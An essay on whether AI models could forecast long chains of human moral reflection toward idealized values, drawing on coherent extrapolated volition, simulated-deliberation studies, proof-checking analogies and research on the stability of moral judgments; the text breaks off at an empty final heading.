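# Building a deep extrapolation of human values from many small, checked steps of reflection

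## Idealized values and the idea of reaching them in small steps

What people say they want depends on what they know and which arguments they have heard. Some theories in moral philosophy account for this by holding that a person should value whatever they would value under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts and having plenty of time to think. Philosophers call the move from the actual person to this better-placed version *idealization*. AI safety researchers took up the idea because someone has to decide what a very capable AI system should aim at, and a system that simply carried out people's present wishes would also act on their mistakes.

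Nobody can observe what a person would value after very long reflection. One proposal is to divide the reflection into small improvements, use an AI model to predict the result of each, test such predictions on real people, and then apply the predictor many times. It is an open question whether tests of single steps justify any trust in the result of hundreds of steps.

### Extrapolated volition

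The best-known proposal to build an AI around idealized values is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), introduces it with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has followed Fred's decision but, in Yudkowsky's terms, has ignored his volition. Fred would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was, and once he opens box A, he will wish he had.

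CEV applies the same idea to everyone alive. The AI would act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would do so only on matters where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a reference site, gives the example that nearly everyone might object to becoming paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings.

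In Arbital's version, a mind can improve in three main ways, by learning more facts, considering more arguments, or understanding itself better. Self-understanding is the least familiar of these. For example, someone might campaign to outlaw green shoes out of what feels like goodness of heart. If they read a printout of their own emotions, they would see a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind about the campaign.

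Arbital describes a case in which the ancient Greeks choose the goals of a superintelligent system. Following their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and the system would have pursued that forever. People today may be just as wrong about something they cannot see, which is a reason to go beyond their stated views even if they are content with them. But letting values change in just any way would not solve the problem, since a civilization could spend a thousand years getting worse, or accidentally wreck its own minds while trying to improve them. Listing directions is meant to pick out the changes that count as improvements without deciding in advance where they lead.

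### How far to extrapolate

In the diamond example, Fred needs only one fact. Yudkowsky then gives him a much harder problem, in which he is a hunter-gatherer from an invented group of islands and has to say what code a benevolent AI should run. He would need years of schooling, answers to moral questions he cannot yet pose, and perhaps a better brain. The different versions of Fred that could result would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those versions.

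Yudkowsky calls this gap *distance*. It depends on how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person and on how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious to him. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky worried about the far end of this scale. He thought a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other unreliably and have a strong urge to run other people's lives. An AI might extrapolate to a medium distance, and the people extrapolated that far could then decide whether to go further. This is already a small chain, in which one imagined self authorizes the next. He wrote that he could see turning the world over to an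 incomprehensible volition, but "I would want there ...".

Yudkowsky also wanted positive instructions ("do this") to lose weight much faster than prohibitions ("don't do that") as the extrapolation moves further from our present selves. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anybody from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky moved this rule from the core of the design to its optional parts, so it is less settled than it sounds.

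Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and approve or reject it. Such a judge could presumably catch a world full of paperclips, but a present-day judge's rejection of anything subtler would be hard to interpret, because good outcomes can horrify people too. Yudkowsky pictured Americans of 1800 confronted with America in 2000. Abolitionists might rejoice at the end of slavery, but most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage. Their disgust would be very weak evidence that moral change had gone wrong in between.

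### Mild and deep idealization

When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described the ideal as a set of upgrades to a mind: add new knowledge, have the person think for a year, or see what they believe after growing up for another fifty years. Researchers could do something like the first in an afternoon. The year of thought would be expensive but possible. Fifty years is longer than most research careers, and the reflection that CEV calls for may go well beyond that.

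In *mild idealization*, someone might learn a fact or spend an afternoon in a good discussion, and an investigator can ask them afterwards what they think. *Deep idealization* means centuries of thought, or a mind far larger than any human one, so the investigator has nobody to ask.

Deliberative polls give a fairly good view of the mild kind. Organizers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large polls, reports substantial "opinion mixing", meaning that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. The pull towards the average was modest, and whether opinions spread out or bunched up depended on the setting. Such mixing is a problem for predicting individuals, because a forecast could get a group's average right and be wrong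 about almost everyone in it.

There is no second survey for checking a prediction about deeply idealized values. As far as anyone knows, people also don't have an inner list of final values that an investigator could compare with the prediction.

### Predicting one step

The small-steps proposal tries to get from the observable kind to the unobservable kind. An *idealization step* is one small, specified improvement in a person's reflection, such as learning a fact, hearing an objection or repairing a contradiction. A *validated step* is a kind of step whose predicted result researchers have compared with what real people concluded after taking it. A *chain* is a sequence of steps in which each starts from the predicted result of the one before. The *starting person* is the real individual, with their present views, at the beginning of the chain, and the *endpoint* is the set of values predicted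 at its end. *Depth* is the number of steps in the chain. Iterated amplification, a method for building a capable AI system out of repeated use of weaker ones, is based on the same hope that many small steps can go far.

A language model is a plausible predictor of how someone would respond to a step of reflection because it has learned from a large record of people arguing, explaining themselves and sometimes changing their minds. In the simplest set-up, researchers give the model a description of a person, such as survey answers or a page about their life, and the material to be read in that step. They ask it how the person would answer a question after reading the material. The real person then reads the same material and answers the question.

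*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses nearly the simplest version of this. A model reads a post that states a view, reads a challenger's reply, and judges whether the reply would change the poster's mind. Its judgment is checked against whether the poster actually awarded the reply a "delta", which marks a changed view. In one condition the model plays the poster, and in the other it predicts as an outside observer. The scoring corrects for chance agreement and distinguishes between accepting arguments that didn't change the poster's mind and rejecting arguments that did. This distinction matters when steps are chained, because a predictor that is too easily persuaded will keep erring in the same direction.

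However, a chain of steps requires more than a yes or no answer. Each step starts from the person as changed by the previous one, so the model has to supply that person's whole changed outlook, most of which nobody has measured.

### Leike's proposal and what followed

Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) is an early plan for simulating reflection with language models. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time but presented the idea as his own rather than OpenAI's.

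The problem he had in mind was practical. Chatbots face millions of questions on which reasonable people differ. A mini-public, meaning a small, randomly chosen group that studies an issue and reaches a decision, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to run. Leike wanted a cheap approximation, and described four stages:

1. Collect value-laden questions, such as how a chatbot should reply to someone who asks about abortion.
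2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with AI assistance, and record the discussions and results.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given background information such as a page or two on that person's upbringing, politics and firm moral views.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

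The measure of success closest to what Leike cared about was whether a simulated mini-public reached the same decision as a real one, but it was also the most expensive. He wanted comparisons with real people to continue while the system was in use, to keep it from generalizing badly. He noted that this works only if the backgrounds used in the simulation belong to real people who could come and deliberate.

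Leike presented this as a concrete step towards CEV, but he did not propose a chain of reflective steps. Full CEV would need simulated people who update their views over time. His simulated people would keep the views of living people, and when humanity changed its mind, someone would record new deliberations and retrain the model. He accepted that this would tie moral progress to the slow human pace. He also left open how to make a simulated person deliberate more intelligently without changing that person's values, a problem that seems worse for a long chain than for his own plan. Education and critical thinking tend to change people's values, and it isn't obvious which of those changes a simulation should keep.

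He listed several drawbacks, including the technical difficulty of simulating people who change their minds. More than three years later, that still looks right. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play Korean citizens considering eight policy questions. Even before any discussion, the main model's answers missed national survey results by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Where the survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the model matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than chance.

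In the simulated discussions, 35 to 50% of the agents changed position over three rounds. But when the researchers reran the discussions so that no agent could see what the others wrote, groups in five of the six models ended up, on average, in nearly the same place as before. I think this is the most damaging result for anyone who wants to predict a step of reflection.

 The step was hearing other people's arguments, and most of the change happened without it.

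Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 real respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed between surveys. The agents were general-purpose models working from a profile, whereas Leike's third stage trains a model on recorded deliberations, so his full proposal might do better.

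Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a Wason puzzle, a logic task about how to test a rule, and replayed the discussions with one model agent for each participant's initial answer. In a comparison based on submitted answers, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. A logic puzzle is only a rough guide to moral argument, but too much agreement is a serious error in a forecast of reflection because convergence is easily mistaken for success.

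### Ana, and some notation

Take an invented person, Ana, who thinks that duties to farm animals are weak. Cruelty for fun is wrong, in her view, but cheap food is reason enough for most of what farms do. Four idealization steps are open to her:

- **A:** she learns facts about what farm animals can feel and how farms keep them.
- **B:** she hears an argument that equal suffering counts equally, whoever suffers.
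- **C:** she hears an argument that special ties, to family or perhaps to one's own species, justify partiality.
- **D:** she repairs contradictions among her views.

Step D involves some judgment. Suppose Ana thinks it is seriously wrong to hurt a dog to save a little money but sees little wrong with hurting a pig to save the same amount, even though she believes pigs suffer as much as dogs. She could give more weight to the suffering of pigs or less to that of dogs. She could also defend the difference by pointing to the bond between people and dogs, and she is more likely to think of this if she has already heard C.

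Her case is close to one that Arbital discusses in explaining why CEV should extrapolate only humans and not other mammals. Part of the explanation is that if nearly everyone would come to care about animals after enough thought, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. If they would not, including animals from the outset might make an error permanent. This argument depends heavily on predicting people like Ana correctly.

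Ana's present state, s₀, consists of her beliefs, values and habits of judgment. A step, T, turns one state into another, so s₁ = T(s₀), s₂ = T(s₁), and so on to sₙ, where n is the depth. The steps can differ. If Ana learns the facts (A) and then hears the argument for equal suffering (B), s₂ = B(A(s₀)). A hat marks a prediction, so ŝ₁ is the model's forecast of s₁. In a chain, the model computes ŝ₂ from ŝ₁ because it doesn't have the true s₁. A patient researcher could watch a real person go through A, B and D, a chain of depth three, but after three hundred steps of new facts, arguments and repairs, the model has only its own earlier forecasts to work from.

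A model could correctly predict where Ana's reflection would lead, and Ana could still object to an AI that acted on the prediction. *Predictive trust* is confidence that the chain forecasts her endpoint correctly, so that ŝₙ is close to sₙ. *Normative trust* is confidence that the endpoint deserves to guide action on her behalf. Normative trust depends on *endorsement*, a person's considered judgment that a change in values is an improvement, and that judgment can vary with when the person makes it. Ana at s₀ may gladly agree to learn about farms and yet be appalled by a description of s₃₀₀. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a formal treatment of how preferences change as people interact with AI, defines a course of change as having reflective endorsement to the degree that the person still supports it when judging by the preferences they finished with. Under that definition, Ana's judgment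 at s₃₀₀ counts and her judgment at s₀ does not.

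## The argument for trusting a long chain, premise by premise

The argument for trusting ŝ₃₀₀, the model's forecast of Ana after three hundred steps, resembles a mathematical induction. To prove that something holds for every whole number, a mathematician proves it for 0 and then proves that if it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. Here, the first premise is that the model has a good description of Ana as she is today, so ŝ₀ is close to s₀. The second premise is that if the forecast is close to the true Ana after k steps, it will still be close after k + 1. Anyone who accepts both premises seems committed to trusting the forecast after any number of steps.

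To get from there to an AI that acts on Ana's behalf, the argument needs five premises:

1. Checks against real people show that the model predicts each kind of step well.
2. Later steps in the chain are of the same kind as the steps that researchers checked.
3. Errors stay within tolerance when steps are joined.
4. Endorsement of each step carries over to the whole change.
5. The endpoint does not depend much on the route.

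### What goes wrong without each premise

Without premise 1, there is no reason to trust even the first step, and we can't assume that the premise holds for current models. The agents that Jang and colleagues built from poll records got even people's starting opinions wrong, so for those agents the induction fails at step 0.

Premise 2 is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose researchers test a model on thousands of people who hear an objection to something they believe, and the model does well. At step 250, Ana hears another objection. This counts as the same kind of step, but she has changed her mind many times by then, the objection may rest on ideas that no living person has had, and nobody like her took part in the tests. If these differences affect how she responds, the model might predict her response wrongly even if the tests measured its accuracy on living people perfectly.

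AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about handing their own research over to AI. *Training AI to do alignment research*, a post defending the idea, attributes to Yudkowsky and the researcher John Wentworth the "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry that people who train an AI on work they don't know how to do will get their own bad ideas back. One possible answer is to train the model on how people revise their views, since good habits of revision might outlast any particular mistake. The small-steps proposal relies on something like this. That seems plausible for a habit such as noticing a contradiction, but less so for deciding which side of the contradiction to give up, which is what Ana has to do about dogs and pigs.

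Premise 3 is needed because "close" is a weaker property than those usually proved by induction. A forecast can become slightly less close with each step until it describes somebody else, even though no single step went badly wrong. Whether that happens depends on how errors combine, especially whether further reflection shrinks or enlarges early mistakes.

If premise 4 is false, the chain could perfectly forecast someone whose values Ana has no reason to adopt. Each step in the chain has a different judge, and by step 300 the judge is someone today's Ana might not recognize. No single person has approved the whole path, and a later judge's approval may itself result from the steps being judged. The premise looks harmless because a similar principle is reasonable when one judge looks at the whole path. Schoenfield (2022), writing about doubt and belief, counts a perspective as permitting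 an attitude if it permits a series of transitions leading to that attitude.

Premise 5 matters because the order in which Ana hears arguments could change what she concludes. If she hears the case for equal suffering and then repairs her contradictions, she may decide that pigs matter as much as dogs, and a later argument about special ties may not move her. If she had heard the argument about special ties first, she might have defended giving dogs more weight. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the order may still matter even under idealized conditions. If so, whoever chooses the order would determine which values Ana ends up with, even if a model could perfectly predict the result of each order.

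### Predictive and normative trust

Premises 1 to 3 support predictive trust along one given route. Premise 5 adds that Ana's reflection leads to roughly one place, so there is a single thing to predict. Normative trust needs all five premises. It depends on the first three because nobody asks the real Ana whether she endorses anything after the early steps, so the model has to predict her endorsement as well as her values. Shao's simulated groups agreed too readily with one another. A model with a similar fault might predict her endorsement too often, which would make a bad chain look well approved.

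Accurately predicting what someone would come to value doesn't by itself justify trusting those values. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. The altruist can fully accept the forecast and still refuse to read the book because they consider it brainwashing. After reading it, they would think it had helped them see the truth. A more accurate forecast would not settle whether the altruist is right before or after reading the book.

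The evidence for the two kinds of trust also differs. Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume*, describes someone who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose £1,000 if the answer is wrong. If they have got such equations right about 95% of the time, it makes sense to pay up to £50 for insurance. Researchers could use a record of one-step forecasts in the same way, to decide how far to rely on the next one. There is no comparable record of people who went through three hundred steps and turned out to deserve authority over their earlier selves, and it is hard to say what would count as an entry in one.

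### The comparison with long proofs

Mathematics offers the most impressive examples of trust in a long chain of steps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026).

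Nobody has to hold all 13 million lines in mind, because Lean has a small trusted core, the kernel, which checks proofs that may come from an untrusted source (Freer and Subramanian 2026, *Lean*). A defender of the chain would like the same arrangement for values. An AI would propose the steps, a simple test would accept or reject each one, and the number of steps would no longer matter much.

The idea that reliable parts make a reliable whole goes back at least to Hume. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739), he pointed out that the longest sum breaks down into additions of two numbers. If any one of those additions were certain, they all would be, and so would the total. But he used this to argue that because nobody is completely certain of a long sum, nobody can be completely certain of a single addition either.

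Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013) turns Hume's worry into an argument about justified belief. Philosophers already knew that risk adds up when someone combines many beliefs. An author can be justified in believing each sentence of a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Schechter's thinker starts with only one belief, draws a simple conclusion from it, draws another from that, and continues for an enormous number of steps, each competent. Since people make slips, the thinker should suspect one somewhere, and so should not believe the final conclusion. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip, a thousand steps have only about a 37% chance of containing none.

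Researchers who know that long chains tend to go wrong should be wary of ŝ₃₀₀ even if the reasoning in this particular chain happens to be flawless. Schechter borrows a parallel example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a pilot works out which way to turn and then learns that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that muddles thinking without the sufferer noticing. The pilot is in fact fine and the answer is correct, but the pilot should still become much less confident in it.

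Mathematicians deal with this by checking again. Hume noticed that their confidence grows each time they go over a proof, and grows further when friends and then the learned world approve. This depends on being able to go back to the line in question, as Lean does even when it checks line nine million. Researchers can't check Ana's 250th step this way, because there is no true s₂₅₀ to compare with the forecast. They have validated the step only by watching other people take steps of that kind, and must infer that hers went well too. This is like trusting a line in a proof because similar lines in other people's proofs have usually been right.

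Even perfect checking doesn't show that a proof proves the right claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 290 results with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code had passed could believe that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

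Similarly, a chain could reach ŝ₃₀₀ without error, and ŝ₃₀₀ might still not be what anyone meant by Ana's considered values. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes a related point in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but mathematicians still have to decide what is interesting and what they value. The proof analogy gives some support to premises 1 to 3 and almost none to premise 4.

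### Growing up as a chain

Ordinary life is a better comparison for premise 4. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a proposal that depends on it. To act well in futures that people today can't evaluate, an AI would ask a person only which near-future person they would most like to hand the decision to, usually a version of themselves a day later. The judgment is local. For example, someone might prefer the tomorrow in which they ate to the one in which they missed a meal. The AI predicts whom that delegate would choose next, and so on through many increasingly wise delegates. It then picks the action that it predicts the last delegate would like.

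Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept that small errors in these choices could send the process "off the rails". They reply that everybody already runs this risk, because people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and people hope to reach good conclusions through the same "bucket brigade". This seems to be the best argument for premise 4. Anyone who gives no authority to the values that result from a series of small, approved changes will have trouble explaining why they should trust their adult values over the ones they had at seven.

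Still, a person who grows up lives through every stage. They run into facts that nobody predicted, and they can be horrified by what they are becoming and try to go back. In a predicted chain, Ana is horrified only if the model predicts that she would be.

The proposal also requires less prediction than the chain does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't expect an AI to predict what people in the distant future will think "in any detail at all". The AI would mostly have to keep people safe and gain influence on their behalf, then wait while they work out what they want. The three writers assume that this is feasible and that people would accept a future in which AI mostly waits. Their comparison with ordinary life therefore gives some support to handing decisions on step by step, but little to the idea that a model can predict today where the steps will end.

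Some manipulation can't be detected by looking at any single day. Christiano, Cotra and Xu give the example of a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and chooses a ten-second advert for someone to watch. Five years later, that person decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and nothing in their deliberation looks wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest comparing this person with the copies who would have existed had they seen other adverts. The person would have been indifferent between the adverts beforehand, yet nearly all of the other copies think the paperclip outcome is bad, which makes the one who chose paperclips suspect.

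They regard this defense as promising but unproven. It uses premise 5 as a test, since agreement between many routes is some evidence that no single influence has captured the result. But the test would miss an influence that is present on almost every route.

### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith's best-known example skips the intermediate steps of reflection. Many theories of idealized values appeal to what a person would want if they had full information. Carlsmith doubts that anything like an ordinary human could hold it all, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal, though he says it is "kind of like happiness", and he thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Present-day Joe would rather have happy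 puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and present-day Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

A chain would at least include a record of each step. Joe could look for the step at which happiness gave way to mirrors, read the argument for the change and see what his previous self thought of it. He could also stop the chain while he still understood it. These advantages over a single leap don't depend on the forecast being right at step 300.

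The reasons for trusting a chain of reflection weaken as the chain gets longer. Carlsmith describes a "ghost" of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much smarter than he is. He trusts it a lot, partly because it is so easy to imagine. He then lets the ghost make copies, alter itself and build a civilization. He keeps rooting for the ghosts as they grow stranger, but his confidence in their values begins to weaken. Making each change small would not obviously prevent this.

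Ana would have the same trouble reading her own chain. The argument at step 260 may use concepts that she acquires between steps 100 and 259. To follow it she would have to go through those steps herself, and then she would no longer be Ana at s₀. Mathematicians have a milder version of this problem, since they can study a proof without becoming someone else. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because in a stricter sense he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

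### Copies who check copies

Another way to make the chain safer is to check each step much more strictly. Carlsmith considers an extremely strict version, in which what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies can take a step of reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years.

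Carlsmith responds by asking why he should use ten copies and not a hundred, or a thousand years and not a billion. The inspectors also reason in steps that could be mistaken, so they need inspectors of their own, and whichever level he stops at goes unchecked. He pictures an endless army of Joes who can't move until their supervisors arrive.

Hume described a similar regress. You doubt a calculation because you sometimes make mistakes. Then you doubt your estimate of how often you make them, and then you doubt that doubt. Hume thought each round must weaken the original belief until nothing was left, although in practice human nature keeps people believing.

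Millican argues that the regress fails. If you estimate your error rate at 5%, the true rate could as easily be lower as higher, so doubting the estimate doesn't have to reduce your confidence. More importantly, your confidence in a sum should depend on how often you get sums right, and your skill at judging your own judgment doesn't change that record.

This is a good answer for predictive trust. Researchers don't need an infinite series of inspectors if they can count how often the forecasts came true, at least at depths where they can still observe real people. They can also repair a faulty checker. Ilunga describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that made an absurdly short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to pass. People could easily tell something was wrong because they knew how much work the real proof had taken, and Lean's developers patched the bug.

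Millican's answer doesn't apply to normative trust. On the view Carlsmith is examining, the outcome of the process is what makes things valuable, so there are no independent facts about value for the copies to get right or wrong. That means there are no past successes to count, however many copies there are.

### Beating the alternatives

The practical reply is that an AI has to act on some set of values, and a method doesn't have to be perfect to be the best one available. Carlsmith leaves room for this reply, since he aims his regress argument at processes meant to define what is valuable and sets aside the more modest task of finding a process one would happily defer to over one's present self.

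How well the reply works depends on what the chain is compared with. Taking a few steps could be clearly better than acting on Ana's present views, especially if she is mistaken about what happens on farms. The chain also has advantages over a leap to galaxy Joe, because it has a history of earlier steps and can be stopped early, but this is weak support for the chain, since nobody has to take the leap.

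A short chain is a much stronger alternative. It could correct Ana's factual mistakes and expose her to the main objections, and researchers could still ask her what she thought of the result. To justify three hundred steps instead of four, someone would have to show that the other 296 add more improvement than error, and success on the first four is weak evidence for that. The best reason to use a longer chain is that some mistakes may be too deep for a short one to correct. The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example might have needed far more than four steps to stop wanting glorious deaths in battle.

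The chain should also be compared with real deliberation, in which people take their time and use AI as a tool. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online discussion of the delegation proposal, one commenter argues that people should decide when and how AI enters this process, rather than having to accept whatever a race to deploy it does to their values. The commenter had never seen a plan to replace normal moral deliberation with AI "that didn't seem really bad to me". This is one person's impression, and real deliberation can also go badly or take longer than some decisions allow. But when a decision can wait, it is difficult to see what the long chain offers that would make up for losing the real person's reactions.

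An experiment could test part of the comparison. Researchers could take volunteers through ten real steps of reflection over several months and compare their final views with three forecasts made at the start: one from a ten-step chain, one from a model that jumps straight to the end, and one that assumes nobody changes their mind. If the chain were less accurate than the no-change forecast, it would have failed against the simplest alternative. If it were the most accurate of the three, that would be a good reason to trust it at depth ten.

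A winning chain might still be more useful for advising people than for deciding on their behalf. Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves in roughly this way, as possible advisers whom the actual person may listen to or ignore. An AI could tell Ana that she would probably come to care much more about pigs and show her the argument most likely to change her mind. She could then decide for herself, without anyone having to assume that her endorsement carries across three hundred steps.

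## Checking one step against real people, and what the check leaves uncovered

Premise 1, that a model can predict the result of each kind of step, is the easiest of the five premises to test, because real people can take a single step in an afternoon. Suppose the step is the first one in Ana's example, learning what farm animals can feel and how farms keep them. A sound test would go roughly like this:

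1. Researchers recruit a few hundred people, ask them how much farm animals matter, and collect whatever background information the model will use.
2. They assign people at random either to read the facts or to join a control group, whose members only answer the questions twice.
3. The model predicts everyone's second answers, including the control group's, and the researchers lock the predictions away before anyone reads the facts.
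4. Both groups answer the questions again after the same interval.
5. The researchers compare the predictions with the real answers, person by person. They also score two simpler forecasts, one in which nobody changes their mind and one in which everybody shifts by the group's average.

The simple forecasts can be hard to beat. Many people don't change their minds at all after one article or conversation, so a model can look accurate just by predicting that no one will.

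The control group is there because people's answers vary even when nothing has happened to them, and researchers could easily mistake that variation for persuasion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared people who discussed a motion with a chatbot to a control group who only read fixed statements. On average, the first group's ratings changed by 0.12 points more than the control group's, with a standard error of 0.17, so the conversation may have had no effect. The chatbots' positions, however, moved a long way towards those of the people they were talking to.

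Models also change their answers when a question is simply repeated, so the model should predict the control group as well. When Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same two-option questions again, with no discussion in between, 16% of the answers changed. The figure ranged from 5% to 30% across the six models.

Researchers should also ask participants after the step whether they consider the change in their views an improvement, and have the model predict their answers. A model that forecasts people's opinions well could still be bad at predicting whether they endorse the change.

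### How far people agree with themselves

If someone gives different answers to the same question from week to week, no model can predict all of them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured this instability in moral judgments. They asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether a character should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

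The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Of the individual ratings, 49% had changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the person had switched between "should" and "should not". Dilemmas like these are deliberately difficult, but people's judgments about them don't seem unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found similar stability in people's answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

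Most of these rating changes don't seem to come from reflection. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session and found that the earlier changes had generally not lasted. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only about 17% of the changes between the first two sessions came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

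A model can score higher than people's agreement with themselves, though researchers often treat that agreement as the upper limit. Suppose someone gives answer X nine times out of ten and answer Y otherwise. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts X will be right 90% of the time. For correlations, the usual correction is to take the square root of the correlation between sessions. If that correlation is 0.66, a perfect forecast of each person's stable view would correlate with their answers in a single session at about 0.81.

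Predicting a *change* is harder, because the measured change contains the noise from both answers. If ρ is the correlation between two answers with no step in between, and r is the correlation between answers before and after the step, the reliability of the measured change is (ρ − r)/(1 − r). The formula assumes that answers are equally spread out both times and that the noise in the two answers is uncorrelated. With ρ = 0.66 and, say, r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.32. Even a perfect forecast of how each person really changed would then correlate with the measured changes at only about 0.57, so researchers might have trouble telling a good model from a mediocre one.

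Asking several related questions each time would help, since much of the noise averages out. Instead of a single answer, researchers can also ask the model for probabilities, such as a 60% chance that Ana will say pigs matter as much as dogs.

These remedies assume that people have a settled view which noise obscures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the possibility that their results mostly reflect measurement error, in which case better questions would solve much of the problem. But some people may not have a settled view. If Ana doesn't, there is no single s₁ for the model to get right, and her next step could start from either of two quite different views.

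### Predicting what a particular person thinks

A model needs a roughly accurate picture of where someone starts before it can predict how they will change. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to conduct two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults, and also surveyed them. They then had a model answer further questions as each person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

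On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the model matched people's answers 60.4% of the time when it had only their demographic details. With the interview and other survey answers, it matched them 72.8% of the time. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

Someone who always guessed the most common answer in the sample would score 59.3%. From that baseline, the model's 72.8% covers about two thirds of the distance to the 79.5% that people score with their own repeat answers. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which overstates the model's performance because it ignores the baseline. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it scored 75.2%, nearly four fifths of the way from the baseline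 to people's own consistency.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives a stronger warning about headline accuracy. On its measure, random answers score 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scores 0.734. Adding detailed personal data raised the score only modestly, and the result was not significantly better than with demographic details alone. The average correlation between simulated and real answers, which shows how well the model distinguishes between people, was about 0.2.

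Models can predict a person's judgments better when that person helps. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a model discuss examples of an AI agent's behavior with each of 30 participants. The model suggested what might be driving their judgments and pointed out features they might have overlooked. A model given the record of this conversation then predicted how the person would judge new cases, and was 9 to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports a study of moral dilemmas with 450 people, in which participants saw a plain-language description of what a model had inferred from their choices. Letting people correct these inferences improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen.

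Both methods would be useful at the start of a chain, but neither forecasts reflection. Blair and colleagues' participants did the reflecting themselves and the model learned from what they said, so this approach works only while there are people to talk to.

Stated values may also be easier to predict than the values people act on. Park and colleagues had participants play economic games in which they could share real money with others or keep more for themselves. The interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict these choices. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). If Ana's concern for animals shows partly in what she will pay for, a good forecast of her survey answers could miss part of it.

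### Predicting how people change

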